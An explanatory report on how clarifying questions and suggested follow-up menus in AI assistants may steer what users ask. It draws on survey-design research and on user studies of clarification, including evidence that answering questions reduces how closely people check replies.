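# How clarifying questions and suggested follow-ups from AI assistants steer what users ask

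## What clarifying questions and suggested follow-ups are, and how they could steer

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Google's AI Mode (the conversational version of Google's search engine) may ask a clarifying question before it answers, to find out what the user wants. After it answers, it may offer suggested follow-ups, which are questions or requests that the user can send with one click or a "yes". This report uses "menu" for any on-screen set of suggested follow-ups or ready-made answers to a clarifying question.

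In research on conversational search, "mixed initiative" means that the user and the system can each take the lead. *Conversational Information Seeking* (Zamani, Trippas and colleagues, 2023) lists it as a feature of conversational systems, along with the ability to help users express or discover what they need. Unlike a page of search results, a menu of suggestions proposes what the user could do next, and whoever writes the menu decides which options are a click away.

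Suppose a user writes, "I have a job offer in another city. What should I think about?" The assistant gives a sensible list of considerations, followed by three buttons: "How do I negotiate the salary?", "Compare living costs" and "Plan the move". These are reasonable follow-ups, but they all assume that the user will accept. Comparing living costs could inform the decision, but listed between the other two it reads as preparation for the move. No button offers "Should I go at all?" or a question about what a partner would do for work in the new city. The user can still type either question, so how much the buttons steer depends on how many users do.

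### The forms a user meets

The simplest form is a clarifying question in prose, such as "Are you more worried about the money or about the move?", which the user answers by typing. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a web developer gives examples from ChatGPT, such as "Would you like code, a step-by-step plan, or a summary?", and asks for buttons to save the typing. Survey researchers distinguish open questions, which people answer in their own words, from closed questions, which they answer by choosing from a list. Clarifying questions like these fall between the two, because they list options but let the user type any reply.

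Clickable answers turn a clarifying question into a closed one. Google was testing them in AI Mode by September 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tests Paginated Follow Up Responses With Skip Button* (2026) describes questions that appear one at a time, each with a skip button. Six days later, *Google AI Mode More Query Expansion Options* (Schwartz, 2026) reported a version that lets the user select several answers. Sachin Patel, the search specialist who spotted the first of these tests, found that when a user submitted an answer, AI Mode used it to write a new query in the same chat.

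Coding agents also give programmers clickable answers. Google's Antigravity CLI, an agent that runs in a command-line window, has a built-in tool for asking the user questions. According to *115/15* (AndyAWD, 2026), the tool accepts several questions at once and requires at least two options for each, so the agent has to supply possible answers before it can ask. In AndyAWD's sample question about overwriting a settings file, the option to go ahead is labeled "(Recommended)".

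Several closed questions together make a form. On 17 November 2026, Patel (2026), in *Google tests table-style questions in AI Overviews that lead to AI Mode*, described a table of about three questions inside an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. After the user answers them all, a button leading to AI Mode appears below the table. Patel compares the layout to that of ChatGPT, whose shopping forms can arrive pre-filled. By 30 November, Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Follow-Up Questionnaire Style*, had reported a multiple-choice questionnaire in AI Mode itself, describing it as the latest in a series that included the two September versions. A form's questions can contain assumptions, as can the answers it offers. A form about the job offer might ask for the size of the household, the rent budget and the start date, and asking for a start date assumes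 that the user has accepted the offer.

Clickable follow-ups have been around for longer. VentureBeat's *OpenAI adds huge set of ChatGPT updates including suggested prompts* reported them in ChatGPT when GPT-4 was still OpenAI's most advanced public model. Logan Kilpatrick, who then handled OpenAI's developer relations, called them "very useful to reduce fatigue". Search Engine Roundtable reported sightings in Google's AI Mode in July 2025 (*Google AI Mode Follow Up Questions With Suggestions*, 2025) and February 2026 (*Google AI Mode Follow Up Search Suggestions*, 2026). By then, some of the suggestions were search phrases rather than questions.

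Suggested follow-ups have since moved out of the chat window. In *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages*, Schwartz (2026) noted that in September 2026 Google was placing normal-looking links at the bottom of AI Overviews. Users might expect these links to lead to a website, but they opened a follow-up question in AI Mode. On 3 December, in *Google AI Overviews Follow Up Query Carousel*, Schwartz (2026) described a row of such queries that users can swipe through. This format is still rare.

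OpenAI's coding agent Codex goes further by putting the suggestion in the message box, where the user would type. OpenAI's release notes for 9 October 2026 (*ChatGPT — یادداشت‌های انتشار*) describe this beta feature, which predicts the user's next message. The user can press Tab to accept the prediction and can edit it before sending. The feature is on by default, but users can turn it off.

The last form is the closing offer, a sentence at the end of an answer such as "Would you like me to draft a reply to the employer?" It suggests a single next request, which the user can make by replying "yes." In March 2026, OpenAI updated its GPT-5.3 Instant model to use fewer teasers such as "If you want...", and in May it announced that the successor, GPT-5.5 Instant, asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. Suggestions are not spreading uniformly, even within one company, since OpenAI reduced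 the offers in its answers and a few months later added predictions in the message box.

The Google dates record when someone, usually Patel, saw a test, and a test may reach few people or disappear. These sightings show that the forms exist and roughly when they appeared, but they are little evidence of how many users see them.

### How people answer, and when they stop short

Survey researchers have long studied how people choose from a list that somebody else wrote. In *Question and Questionnaire Design*, Krosnick and Presser (2009) divide answering a question into four steps. Respondents interpret the question and work out its intent, search their memories for relevant information, combine what they recall into a single judgment, and translate that judgment into one of the answers on offer. Respondents who carry out all four steps thoroughly are optimizing.

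People often don't go through all four steps carefully. They satisfice, which means they settle for the first acceptable answer instead of searching for the best one. Krosnick and Presser describe a weak and a strong form, with many degrees in between. Weak satisficers go through all four steps, but they think less about what the question means, search their memories less, and stop at the first answer that seems good enough. Strong satisficers skip the memory search and the judgment. They look to the wording for a hint of an answer that would be easy to pick and defend, and if they find none, they may pick at random.

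The implicit question under the job-offer answer is what the user wants to know next. Retrieval here means recalling one's own concerns, perhaps a parent who lives nearby, a lease, or a boss one likes. Judgment means working out which of them matters most. The user then chooses between clicking a button and typing in the text box. The three buttons let the user skip straight to this choice. A weak satisficer thinks for a moment, sees the salary question and finds it good enough. A strong satisficer skips retrieval and judgment and clicks "Plan the move" because it is there.

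People are more likely to satisfice when the task is difficult or when they have low ability or motivation. Difficulty comes from both the question itself and the setting, such as an interviewer who reads too fast or a distraction in the room. Ability covers skill at complex thinking, practice in thinking about the topic, and whether the person has already formed a view. Motivation depends, among other things, on how much the topic matters to the person, whether their answers seem likely to have useful consequences, and how tired they are.

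For the user with the job offer, these factors conflict. Motivation should be high, since the decision may shape years of the user's life. But the task is hard, because it asks for a consideration the user has not yet thought of, and someone who has never moved for work has had little practice. This is a problem for the designer, because the users who most need a suggestion are also the least able to see what the suggestions leave out. Kilpatrick's remark about fatigue fits the same pattern, because if buttons appeal most to tired users, they appeal most to people who are already inclined to satisfice. This is an inference from survey theory, not a measurement.

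Assistant users differ from survey respondents, and most of the differences suggest that users are harder to steer. Some respondents fill in a questionnaire out of automatic compliance or because they have to, whereas users come to an assistant with a goal. Zamani and colleagues build their account of the field around a need that existed before the conversation began. Users can also ignore the buttons and type, but it is uncertain how much this protects them, since people in survey experiments mostly keep to the listed answers even when the list includes an "other".

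The user also sees a result within seconds and can try again, while a respondent normally gets no feedback after ticking the wrong box. Users will notice if they click "Compare living costs" and get figures for the wrong city. But if they get an excellent guide to negotiating a salary, they have no sign that a more important question went unasked.

Surveys and assistants also differ in what counts as an error. Any effect of a survey's answer list is a fault, because a survey is supposed to measure opinions without altering them, whereas an assistant that helps people discover what they need is supposed to have an effect. Survey research can therefore suggest where menus are likely to change behaviour, but experiments with assistants are needed to measure the size of the change, and whether the change is welcome is a separate question.

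### Steering, narrowing and harm

Steering is the difference between what users ask with a menu and what they would have asked without it, whether that difference is good or bad for them. A click does not prove steering, because someone who clicks "How do I negotiate the salary?" may have been about to type the same words. Steering can also happen without a click. A user may read the three buttons, conclude that the conversation is now about logistics, and type a question about removal firms. Some users would have asked nothing more without the menu, so for them the whole extra question is steering.

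Nobody can observe the same person at the same moment both with and without a menu, so the comparison has to be between groups. The no-menu baseline is what comparable users ask when no menu appears.

Narrowing is steering that reduces the variety of what is asked, by one user or across users. Suggestions can reduce variety across users without reducing it for each user. Over a long conversation, one person may ask about more subjects with suggestions than without them, while thousands of people ask about the same subjects in the same order. A designer would notice this only by comparing conversations, since each one would look varied when read alone.

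A menu harms users if it leaves them worse off by their own standards, which is a separate question from whether it steers them or narrows what they ask. Suppose a button under the job-offer answer reads "Is the offer in writing?", and most users click it before they resign from their present job. The menu has steered them and narrowed what they ask, but it has probably helped them. A menu that spreads users over a dozen trivial questions adds variety, but it may keep some of them from asking the one question they needed to ask. Evidence of steering is therefore a reason to look for harm, but it doesn't prove that harm occurred.

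Variety needs a number if anyone is to say that it fell. A common choice is entropy, a measure in bits of how evenly questions spread over themes. Sort the questions into themes, let *pᵢ* be the share that falls on theme *i*, and compute

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where the sum runs over all themes with at least one question. Say users ask about four themes equally often: whether to accept, the salary, living costs and the move. Each share is 1/4, and log₂(1/4) is −2, so each theme contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 and the total is 2 bits. If 70% of the questions fall on the salary and 10% on each of the others, entropy drops to about 1.36 bits. If every question is about the salary, it is zero.

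Entropy ignores which themes are popular, so it can detect narrowing but miss steering. For example, without a menu, half the users might ask whether to accept, a quarter about money and a quarter about the move. With a menu, half might ask about money, a quarter whether to accept and a quarter about the move. Entropy is 1.5 bits in both cases, even though at least a quarter of the questions have changed theme and fewer users ask about the decision itself. Entropy also depends on how finely the questions are sorted. Splitting "money" into salary and living costs raises entropy even if users ask the same questions, so two entropy figures are comparable only if they come from the same list of themes.

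## Deciding whether to ask before answering

A clarifying question is useful when a request fits several replies and only the user knows which one they want. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the example "book a flight to London", which does not specify the budget, the departure time or whether a layover is acceptable. Even a very capable model cannot work these out alone. Dong and colleagues base the decision to ask on three things, whereas a common approach considers only the first: how ambiguous the request is, how much harm a wrong action would do, and how much effort the question requires of the user.

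### What a question is worth

If only ambiguity matters, the assistant should ask about the attribute that leaves the most uncertainty. Tran, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Guided Diversification and Preference Elicitation in Agentic Recommendation Systems*, built a car recommender that works this way. It filters a database by what the user has said so far, then computes the entropy of each unspecified attribute, a measure of how evenly the remaining cars are spread over its values. If 40% run on gasoline, 35% are hybrids and 25% are electric, the entropy of fuel type is 1.56 bits. If 95% have the same kind of transmission, the entropy of transmission is only 0.29 bits, so asking about it would rarely change which cars a user ends up with. The recommender asks about the attribute with the highest entropy and stops when none reaches 0.3, or when the user gives terse replies or asks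 to skip ahead.

A smaller example shows how the bits are calculated. A user wants to eat out, and the assistant knows eight restaurants, each equally likely to be the user's choice, so the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Four of the restaurants have a terrace, so "Do you want to sit outside?" leaves four candidates whichever way the user answers. Four candidates are 2 bits of uncertainty, so the question yields 1 bit. Only one restaurant is vegan, so "Do you want the vegan place?" leaves no uncertainty one time in eight, and seven candidates, or 2.81 bits, the rest of the time. On average 2.46 bits remain, so this question yields only 0.54.

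Both figures assume that the user has a definite answer and gives it correctly. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first assumption with a game where a model guesses a famous person. In its example, "European?" yields 0.80 bits. "Thrash metal or death metal?" yields 0.01, although the model is almost as unsure of the reply, because even someone who knew the person's identity could not predict it. The second assumption fails fairly often. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people answered questions to find a target product, and 12–17% of their answers contradicted its description. If users got the terrace question wrong 15% of the time, its yield would fall from 1 bit to about 0.39.

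A question can also yield a lot of information and still be useless. Suppose the user only wants to know whether they can get dinner near the station on a Monday, and all eight restaurants are open. The terrace question still yields 1 bit, but the reply is "yes" either way. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) make this objection to information gain in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* and use the value of information instead. In Dong and colleagues' version, the assistant estimates how good its best reply would be now and how good it would be, on average, after the user answered the question. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

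Suppose the assistant must name one restaurant, and its reply is worth 1 if it names the user's choice and 0 otherwise. The expected value is 1/8 without a question and 1/4 after the terrace question. It is also 1/4 after the vegan question, because the assistant is certain one time in eight and otherwise picks one of seven (1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 1/7). If the assistant can ask only once, the two questions are therefore equally useful, even though the terrace question gives nearly twice as many bits of information. Each raises the expected value by 0.125, so either is worth asking if the burden on the user is 0.05, but not if it is 0.2. If the right restaurant were worth 10, both would be worth asking even with a burden of 0.2.

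Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this rule in simulations with GPT-5.4-mini on ambiguous factual questions. Two methods based on uncertainty were nearly as accurate but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. The rule still depends on the model's own estimates. Dong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 1 point for guessing an animal correctly and 10 for diagnosing an illness correctly. With a penalty of 0.05 points per question, their method beat the best tuned alternative by 1.36 points. With a penalty of 0.20 points, it still asked too many questions and scored −0.96, while a system that asked none scored 0.

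All these calculations cover only the possibilities the system already holds. The terrace question still counts as 1 bit even if the user would rather have a picnic. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) acknowledges that its measure of information gain needs the complete set of possibilities in advance. A language model can propose the possibilities itself, but Choudhury and colleagues found that models concentrate their confidence on a few and have trouble conveying the full range, even with careful prompting.

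Open questions can bring out answers that the system hasn't listed. In *GuessingGame* (2025), a LLaMA model had to identify a hidden object without a list of candidates. It succeeded in 39.4% of games when it could ask any kind of question and in 97.4% when it could ask only open-ended ones. However, another language model gave the answers, and a person might not have the patience to do so. The value-of-information calculation favors closed questions because the program has to average over every possible reply, so Dong and colleagues restrict the user to yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. A system built this way will produce menus whether or not they suit the user, who may settle for a listed answer when the right one is missing.

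### What users gain, and when they engage

Early evidence from people favored asking questions first. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, Tix (2024) asked people to request a short document, such as a letter or a memo. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Gemini Pro asked them three open questions, then wrote one version using their answers and another using only the request. Across 71 responses, users preferred the version based on their answers 41 times and the other version 25 times, and had no preference 5 times. A gap this large would be unlikely if the questions made no difference (p = 0.028, below the usual significance threshold of 0.05). In 36 cases the user then refined a document, and afterwards the preference was 18 to 13, which is not significant. Refining may have let people supply what was missing, but with half as many responses, a real difference could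 also have gone undetected.

The comparison wasn't quite even, because the model was instructed to include "creative original insights" only when it wrote the version based on the answers. In the exit survey, which is more relevant to steering, 74% of the 65 participants agreed that answering had made them think about their request in ways they hadn't before. The questions changed what some people wanted, and a calculation that treats the user's wish as fixed and hidden doesn't account for that. Tix's users liked this effect, and they found thought-provoking questions more valuable than requests for simple facts.

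People also liked being asked about their health. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss a health question of their own with two assistants, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of it that Google had tuned to seek context. Participants used the two in random order, without knowing which was which. They preferred the tuned version for helpfulness, for the relevance of its questions and for how well it fitted their situation. A column beside its questions showed the best answer so far, so they did not have to wait for one.

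Poor clarifying questions can do harm, even when a good one follows. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues gave 89 people search tasks on a page modeled on Bing. One task was to plan a vacation in Bellevue, Washington. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five Bellevues to choose from, and a poor one asked what the user would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. People spent an average of 31 seconds on the results page when a good question followed another good one, but only 18 seconds when it followed a poor one. They also scrolled less and saved fewer results after the poor one.

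Good questions therefore deepened the search compared with poor ones, but people who saw no questions spent even longer on each results page, 47 seconds. On a five-point scale, people rated their satisfaction at 3.33 both in sessions without questions and in sessions where one good question followed another, but at 2.97 where one poor question followed another. Few of these differences in averages are statistically significant, but they suggest that asking a bad question is riskier than asking none.

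*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) examines when Bing users respond to clarifying questions. It covers 74.6 million showings of a panel with a clarifying question and up to five clickable answers. People clicked more when their query was long, and queries phrased as natural-language questions drew clicks at 1.58 times the average rate. People also clicked far more often when the clarifying question was specific, such as "Who are you shopping for?", than when it was "What would you like to know about...?", which fits almost any query.

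In the logs, clarifying questions drew clicks at 1.52 times the average rate when the query's topic had many sides, but at only 0.70 times the average when its words had several meanings. Zamani and colleagues suggest that one meaning usually dominates and that the search results already cover it, so people skip the question. In a later survey of the field, Zamani and colleagues caution that findings like these may depend on the interface. On a results page, users can ignore the question and go straight to the links, but in a chat the question often appears in place of the answer, so users may click just to get past it.

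### What happens once the user has answered

The studies so far measure whether people like the questions or the replies, not how closely they check a reply after answering questions. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people, half of whom answered clarifying questions. Each person worked through three of six everyday scenarios written for the study: buying earbuds, getting a smart lock installed, a trip to New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner.

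Each scenario contained three smaller decisions, each with a stated requirement and a preference left open. For example, the smart lock had to be in place within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked one group about two of the three decisions, and each question offered two answers, with a benefit and a drawback for each. The other group was asked no questions and got a reply based on randomly chosen preferences.

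Each participant saw three replies, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. A faulty reply about the lock might recommend one that the buyer can install themselves, as requested, but that takes two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch the fault by comparing the reply with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen. They then either accepted the reply unchanged, or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant.

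People who had answered questions reviewed the reply for 55 seconds on average, instead of 81. They accepted 60% of replies unchanged, instead of 46%, so the share of replies that led to a further request fell from 54% to 40%. A menu shown before the answer had reduced what people asked after it. The finer measures are less uniform:

| Measure | No questions | After questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
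| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Requests for a different option out of preference (share of all replies) | 19% | 11% | 0.023 |
| Faulty paragraphs left unchanged | 57% | 66% | 0.12 |
| Faults named in a request | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Faults that people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | 0.075 |
| Replies for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% | 0.22 |

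Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct replies and 13 for faulty ones, and people told the two apart about as well as before. How much this matters depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If one reply in ten were faulty and the same rates held, people would accept 13 more faulty replies and 135 more correct ones out of every 1,000. The rates might not hold, though, since people who rarely see a faulty reply may check even less.

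Acceptance rose partly because the questions let the assistant follow people's actual preferences. Without questions, the reply followed preferences picked at random, so people had more reason to ask for something else, and such requests fell sharply when the assistant had asked first. After questions, people also left more faulty paragraphs alone and named fewer faults, but neither difference is significant. Both differences point toward less scrutiny, and a larger study might confirm them, but this one does not show that clarifying questions make people miss more faults overall.

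A comparison within the group that answered questions gives stronger evidence. These people accepted 60% of faulty replies when the fault involved a topic the questions had touched on, and 43% when it involved another topic (p = 0.019). In their requests, they named 23% of the faults on topics the questions had touched on and 37% of the other faults. The questions had been about preferences, while the faults concerned requirements, so an answer about who would install the lock gave the assistant no new information about the deadline.

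Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. The first draws on the idea from conversation research that a question and its answer show both speakers they understand each other well enough to go on. When an assistant has asked about the installation and visibly used the answer, the installation seems settled to the user. The ratings fit this account. People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood their needs better (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and felt less need to double-check (5.1 against 5.7). Their trust in the assistant did not change significantly, so they may have relaxed about this task without thinking more highly of the assistant.

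The other explanation is that people skim a paragraph that matches their own choice because it looks right. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because everyone who answered questions also received a personalized reply. Adding a control group that answered questions and then got an impersonal reply would help. Familiarity may also explain some of the time saved, since these people had already thought about two of the three decisions before timing began, which was only when the reply was complete.

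Other design choices limit how far the results generalize. The researchers prepared all the replies in advance, and participants sent a fixed first request by pressing a button, so they didn't have to describe a need of their own. They also didn't have to live with the lock or the apartment, and people may check more when they do. On the other hand, the faults were relatively easy to notice. In a pilot with 21 people, six caught a broken requirement and only one caught a factual error.

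Explanations and links to sources also affect whether users ask follow-up questions. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people answers from a model, with or without an explanation. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, and made them less likely to ask follow-up questions. Links to sources also reduced follow-up questions, but lowered reliance on incorrect answers. A drop in follow-up questions may therefore mean that people have what they need or that they have stopped checking.

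### Ask, assume or answer first

An assistant that doesn't ask a clarifying question can guess one reading and state its assumption, or give an answer that covers several readings and let the user correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared asking with acting first. When simulated users could correct a reply, their program asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Correcting a wrong answer reveals what the user wants, much as answering a clarifying question does, and sometimes the first answer is right.

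Their simulated user was instructed to correct any answer that missed its intent, but Zheng's participants accepted 39% of faulty replies even without questions. Some faults are easier to notice than others. Someone who asked about Bellevue, Washington will notice at once that an answer is about Nebraska, but could easily miss a two-week delivery time. The case for answering first is therefore strongest when a misreading would be obvious. Designers should not count on users to correct a misreading hidden in a detail.

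Asking first makes sense when the plausible readings of a request lead to different replies and a wrong one would be expensive, hard to undo or hard to spot. Booking a nonrefundable flight meets this test, and so does overwriting a settings file. The user must also be able to answer. Someone who can't yet say whether they want a hybrid or an electric car will guess, and the assistant will treat the guess as a preference. The decision to ask should depend on the benefit to the user, since a shop may have its own reasons for having its assistant ask about the budget.

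When one interpretation of a question is much more likely than the others, the assistant can assume it and say so. When Bing asked people which version of Windows they were looking for, "Windows 10" got more than ten times as many clicks as any other version. An assistant that asked the same question would make most users click to confirm the obvious. A first line such as "This is for Windows 10; tell me if you have another version" takes almost no time to read and lets users with other versions correct the assumption. It has to come before the instructions that depend on it, or some users will follow the wrong ones.

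Answering first suits a user who is still exploring. The person with the job offer asked what to think about, and one reply can cover the money, the move and whether to go at all. Asking "Are you more worried about the money or about the move?" would narrow the subject before the user had seen what it includes. If more context would improve the answer, the assistant can show a provisional answer beside its questions, as in the layout Sayres and colleagues used. In any layout, users should be able to decline a question and proceed, as Dong and colleagues recommend.

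Models do not yet reliably decide on their own when to ask. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from long tasks and had another model judge the agents' questions. In trials where agents asked questions, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary ones 38% of the time, and Gemini models asked too little 31% of the time. Newer models have since been released, but more reasoning may not solve the problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they spent the extra effort on improving the answer.

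An assistant that asks a clarifying question should check its reply most carefully on the points it asked about, because users are most likely to overlook faults there. Zheng and colleagues propose such a check, along with a note on which requirements the assistant has verified and which parts of the reply still rest on assumptions. In the lock example, the assistant could note that the reply fits the user's wish to install it themselves, but that the delivery date still needs checking against the one-week deadline. They warn against simply marking the installation as "covered", because that could make users even less likely to check the date.

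## Choosing between an open question and a list of answers

The designer of an assistant that asks clarifying questions has to decide whether users answer in their own words or pick from a list. Survey researchers debated this choice in the early days of their field and settled on lists. Salganik and Levy (2015), in *Wiki Surveys*, attribute this mainly to convenience, since a fixed set of answers is far easier to analyze. An assistant built on a language model can read free text, so convenience is now a much weaker reason to use a list. The case for a list now depends on how it benefits the user, which in turn depends on how it changes the answers.

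### What changes when people see a list

Researchers usually compare the two forms in a split-ballot experiment, which means that they put different versions of a question to comparable groups and compare the replies. One such experiment comes close to the job-offer example. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. One group answered freely and the other chose from a card with five answers. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report the results:

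| Most preferred in a job | Chosen from the card | Given in people's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | somewhat lower |
| Anything else | about 1% | nearly 60% |

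More people chose advancement than income when they picked from the card, but far fewer named advancement than income when they answered in their own words. If an assistant asked 1,000 users this question before advising them, and the same rates held, it would write about advancement for 172 of them with the card and for 18 without it.

In the open version, 17.0% mentioned satisfaction or liking the job, and 15.4% mentioned pleasant or enjoyable work. With only five answers to choose from, people like these may have picked "a feeling of accomplishment" as the nearest match without having changed their minds. An assistant couldn't know this and might recommend the more demanding job to someone who wanted an enjoyable one.

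Schuman and Presser considered whether they had simply written a bad list. They wrote a new one based on people's answers to the open question and ran two more experiments. The new list still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the open question and the list still gave different shares for the categories they had in common.

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a similar comparison from a poll taken after the 2008 presidential election. Pollsters asked people which one issue had mattered most to their vote. When people heard a list of five issues that included the economy, 58% chose it; without a list, 35% named it. People who heard the list could volunteer another issue, but only 8% did, while 43% of those who answered without it named something that wasn't on it. The pollsters shuffled the issues for each person, so the economy's position in the list doesn't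 explain the difference.

More people named the economy when given the list, mainly because the list drew answers away from issues it left out. The economy's share of answers among the five listed issues hardly changed. Assuming nearly everyone gave an answer, about 57% of the people without a list named one of those five issues, and the economy made up 61% of those answers (35 out of 57). With the list, it made up 63% (58 out of 92).

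Schuman and Jacqueline Scott found a much larger effect in 1987. They asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. One version of the question listed four problems that people rarely raise themselves: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution. Only about 2% of those who answered without the list named any of the four. With the list, 60% chose one, although the question invited them to name a different problem if they preferred. The teaching text *Other problems with polls* reports a similar gap from Schuman and Presser's work. Asked what matters most in preparing children for life, 61.5% picked "To think for themselves" when it was listed, but only 4.6% gave that answer unprompted.

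An open question and a list can produce the same top answer but a different order below it. In October 2012, the health policy organization KFF asked one group of voters to name the issue that mattered most to their vote and another group to rate nine issues. KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?* (2012) reports that the economy came first in both groups. Foreign policy was among the top three issues named but came seventh of the nine rated. Only 8% named the federal deficit, but it was at or near second place in the ratings. The percentages aren't comparable between the groups, because one group named an issue or two and the other rated all nine.

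None of these experiments establishes which form of a question is better. Kalton and Schuman point out that there is usually no outside record to check an opinion against, so a split ballot can show only that the form affects the answers. For someone designing a menu, the experiments are good evidence that the options steer people, but they do little to show that the steering is harmful.

### Why a list has this effect

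A list can remind people of things they know but would not have thought of. *Assessing frequency reports of mundane behaviors* (Schwarz, 1988) describes an experiment about eating out over three months. When researchers asked for one total, people reported an average of 20.5 restaurant dinners. When they asked separately about Chinese, Greek, Italian, American, Mexican and fast-food restaurants, the average was 26.0. Researchers generally trust the higher figure in such cases because people tend to forget everyday events, although nobody checked these dinners against receipts.

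A list of answers can also affect what people later write in their own words. Pew Research Center puts open questions near the start of a survey because people who have already answered closed questions on the same topic are much more likely to mention ideas from them. Similarly, a user who reads three buttons about a move and then types a question may mention ideas from the buttons.

People also use the answers on offer to work out what a question means. In one study Schwarz describes, researchers asked two groups the same question about how often they felt "really irritated", but gave them different scales. One ran from several times a day to less than once a week, and the other from several times a year to less than once every three months. When then asked for examples, the first group gave milder ones, which showed that the scales had led the groups to understand the question differently.

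Numeric scales also suggest what is normal. In an experiment that Schwarz and three colleagues published in 1985, 132 German adults reported how much television they watched a day. Among those given a scale from "up to ½ hour" to "more than 2½ hours", 16.2% reported watching more than 2½ hours. Among those given a scale that began at "up to 2½ hours", 37.5% did. Respondents tend to assume that the middle of a scale describes the average person, and they estimate their own habits from there.

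People rely more on the scale when they know less about what they are estimating. In a later study, American students estimated weekly television viewing on a low or a high scale. The scale changed the share of answers above ten hours by 32 percentage points when students reported on themselves, and by 58 points when they reported on a "typical undergraduate".

The form in the job-offer example asks for a rent budget, but someone who has never lived in the new city doesn't know what rent is normal there. If the options run from "under $1,500" to "over $3,000", the user may conclude that $2,200 is ordinary, settle on that budget and ask about apartments at that price. An empty box for a number doesn't suggest a typical rent. Krosnick and Presser usually prefer open questions for quantities, since a number needs no interpretation afterwards.

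Finally, a list saves effort. Users don't have to search their memories or find words, and those willing to settle for an acceptable answer can stop at the first one they see. The experiments on elections and jobs can't distinguish this explanation from the other two. A person who chose "chances for advancement" from the card may have needed the reminder, may have taken the card as a guide to what counts as an answer, or may have wanted to get on with the interview. The difference matters to designers because a list helps someone who needed a reminder but probably doesn't help someone who just wanted to move on.

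### Splitting, merging and leaving out

Even when two lists cover the same topics, the way they divide them affects what people choose. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked half of a sample whether it was more important for President Bush to focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% said foreign policy. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", which was only one part of foreign policy, and 52% chose it.

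Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein, in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, tested this kind of effect while keeping the options the same. They gave 299 people menus of six items in two categories, such as three animal charities and three environmental ones. Each menu listed the items in one category on separate lines and grouped the other three on a single line, such as "An environment-based charity: your choice of either...", followed by the three names. Everyone could read all six names and typed their choice, so every option took the same work to select. Some participants, drawn at random, received what they had chosen.

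When the animal charities had separate lines, 85% of participants chose one of them, compared with 53% when the charities shared a line. For books on behavioral science, the figures were 79% and 32%. Separate lines raised a category's share by an average of 36 percentage points across all four menus and 28 across the whole series of experiments.

Tannenbaum and colleagues first considered whether people choose options on separate lines more often because those options draw more attention. More attention should make an unpleasant option less attractive, so they offered 201 people a choice of household chores. People still chose indoor chores more often when those chores had separate lines (82% against 44%). A better explanation is that people read the layout as a sign of what others choose. In another experiment, participants guessed that items with their own lines were more popular, by 23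 points on average. These guesses accounted statistically for about half of the effect on choice.

The researchers then asked some people to estimate the popularity of each category before they saw the menu. Forming a view beforehand protected them somewhat, reducing the effect from 41 points to 29.

Other research on such groupings has had more mixed results. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) found weaker effects among people with more relevant experience or stronger preferences. In one of its experiments, people chose candy from several bowls. Zax, Bass and colleagues ran three similar experiments with 300 participants and found no clear effect, while a registered replication by Li and Feldman succeeded. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated a related set of studies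 on probability estimates with 603 people. Most of the findings held up, with smaller effects, but there was no consistent support for the one study in which people made an actual choice. The direction of the effect on a worded menu seems fairly certain, but designers shouldn't expect an effect of 28 points.

In the job-offer example, adding "Should I go at all?" to the three buttons would put the decision on the menu, but three of the four options would still be about accepting. A user might infer that most people in this situation are already planning their move. A different menu could put the preparations on one line ("Plan for accepting") and split the decision into "What would I give up by leaving?", "What would my partner do there?" and "Could I get a better offer where I am?" Both menus cover accepting and deciding, but they would probably lead to different conversations.

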